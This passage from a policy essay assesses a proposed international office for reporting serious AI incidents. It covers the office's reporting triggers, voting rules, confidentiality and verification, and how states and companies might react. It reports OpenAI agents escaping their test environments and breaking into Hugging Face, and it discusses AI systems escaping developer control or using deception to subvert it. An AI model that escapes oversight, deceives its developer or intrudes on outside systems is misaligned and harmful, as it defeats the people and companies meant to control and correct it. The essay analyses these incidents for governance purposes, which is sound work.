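| Function | Receive reports of serious AI incidents, warn those at risk and publish the lessons. The office cannot inspect, license or punish anyone. |
| Members | The 18 founders, then any state that names a contact point and accepts the text. Developers join by signing a reporting agreement. |
| Trigger, part one | Report within 72 hours, even if nobody came to harm, when a thief takes a model's weights, a system acts outside its developer's control, or a model gives real help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. |
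| Trigger, part two | Report any other incident that affects 100,000 people and at least two countries. Incidents with the same cause count as one. |
| Voting | Members seek consensus for 60 days, then decide by two-thirds. An outvoted member may publish its reasons and opt out of a new trigger. |
| Findings | The staff issue at most five a year. The state or company concerned must answer publicly within 90 days. |
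| Other seats | Two each for companies, researchers and civil society, through an open call with published criteria. Holders may speak but not vote, and the office pays their costs. |
| Confidentiality | Only the staff see a full report. Those at risk learn what they need to protect themselves. Regulators may not use a report against the company that filed it, unless the company hid or falsified facts. |
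| Expiry | Five years, unless two-thirds of members renew it. Until then, one report satisfies every member's own reporting rules. |

Most of these provisions have precedents. The first part of the trigger follows the cases that Gomez and colleagues would escalate at once. The second borrows from the EU's rules on computer failures in finance, whose thresholds include 100,000 clients and two member states, and which require firms to add related failures together. Other industries already report events that hurt nobody. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes an American nuclear plant that notified its regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' AI rules and includes coverage of near misses among its six criteria for incident reporting.

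The confidentiality rule comes from aviation. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and reporting systems give people limited immunity to encourage them to come forward. The drawback is that the public learns less, and a regulator may know about a company's mistake but have to prove it with other evidence.

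When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the office would have required OpenAI to report the incident within three days, whatever the damage. The staff could have warned other sites that host models, and if they had issued a finding, OpenAI would have had 90 days to explain what it had changed. Under California's law, as Gomez and colleagues read it, an incident that has hurt nobody counts only if the model used deception to subvert its developer's controls.

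The office would handle harms with no single starting point poorly. OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If this were treated as an incident, it would have no end date. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators instead watch for abnormal changes in such figures, as banks do with fraud losses, but companies would first have to agree on what to count. An office with one narrow job would probably leave this work to another body.

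### Four likely answers

The United States would probably stay out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but his government did not sign. It prefers its own arrangements, including the planned channel with Beijing and an agreement President Trump reached with AI executives in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes that agreement as mainly self-regulation. Washington might still tolerate the office, which cannot inspect or license anybody. The most likely dispute would be over information, because American officials would not want 18 foreign governments to learn about a weakness in an American model before they did. They could press companies to report at home first.

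China's developers did not sign either. Beijing has argued that every country needs a seat, so it would object to a text that 18 other countries had written outside the UN. It could also point to its own proposed organisation in Shanghai. It might accept the office's list of triggers without joining. If the two powers adopted that list for their own channel, they would have the definition they lack, and the office would have influenced the two most important countries outside it. But the channel was still a plan in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

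A developing country would have more reason to join, since it would receive warnings that nobody sends it now. But it would also want compensation and emergency powers that the office doesn't offer. When asked at the summit, Mottley agreed that an AI developer should pay for the damage if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to shut off the developer's models in an emergency. Warnings also do little for a government that has nobody who can act on them, so the founders would have to pay for staff and training in poorer member states, which would already begin to expand the office's narrow job.

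Leading companies would be divided. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta had not when Stanciuc reported on it. Signing required little, and a reporting duty would require more. Companies would worry about leaks to competitors and lawsuits from victims. In return, one report would replace as many as 18, provided that members passed their own reporting laws. The single report is the only part of the design that makes expiry painful for a company, and it has no effect on governments outside the group.

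A company would also decide, at least at first, whether an event met the trigger. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* acknowledges a similar weakness in its own scheme, which gives developers a reason to make as few safety claims as possible so that fewer events need reporting. With the office, companies would be tempted to describe an escape as a test that went slightly wrong.

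The office could therefore open, and its voting rule would let it keep making decisions, since only 12 of its 18 members would need to agree. But its work would still stall, because most of the largest developers would answer to governments that had not joined, and it would be hard to tell when a company had withheld information.

### Would a weak forum for everyone be better?

Some people would rather not found such an office, arguing that a strong body loses the states it most needs to influence and takes attention away from the places where those states still talk. Pielemeier and colleagues think WSIS succeeded partly because it did not pursue a global treaty, and they urge the AI Dialogue to build on the open, non-binding processes of the Internet Governance Forum. By Guterres's count, the Dialogue's first meeting brought in 111 countries that had never taken part in any discussion on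 AI, far more than a club of 18 could include. Cihon and colleagues add that if a prominent AI institution failed publicly, it could undermine confidence in better plans later.

This argument is strong for bodies that make rules for everybody, because a rule that the United States and China ignore leaves the main danger in place. It is weaker for reporting, where each additional member supplies or receives useful information even if others stay away. The forum and the office could also coexist. Cihon and colleagues mention claims that an American-led climate partnership helped the wider effort by winning voluntary commitments from countries with no duties under the Kyoto Protocol. Much depends on whether American companies would report to an office that their own government had declined to join. It is encouraging that four of them, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the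 Paris Call when their government had declined to, but signing did not itself require them to disclose anything.

### Is checking the real obstacle?

A more basic objection is that institutional design matters little until governments can detect cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several proposals for international control of computing power, including a treaty on secure chips and a "pause button" for training. All of them depend on technology that is not yet reliable enough, such as chips that record their own use and cryptographic proof that a developer trained a model within the rules. On this view, diplomats should work on verification before they negotiate voting rules.

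Scher and colleagues agree that verification is central but think much of it is possible with existing methods. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their proposed agreement would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips. They believe these measures would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, though they concede that better algorithms could weaken them and that the political will does not exist.

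If they are right, verification is partly an institutional question. Somebody has to employ the inspectors, decide when they may demand a visit and control what they report, and the United States and China would fight over each of these as hard as governments fought over the root zone. If they are wrong, a well-designed body could still collect reports and compare tests, but it could not police a limit on training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives another reason for caution about modeling inspectorates on the atomic ones, which is that governments shared a reaction to Hiroshima but do not yet share one to AI.

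The incident office would need far less checking than a ban on training, but it would still need some. When an AI system attacks another company, the victim can report it too, as Hugging Face could have done. But if a system escapes its limits inside its developer's own network and engineers shut it down, there is no outside witness. The office would then depend on employees to report the incident through the secure whistleblower channels promised by the governments that signed the Paris Call.
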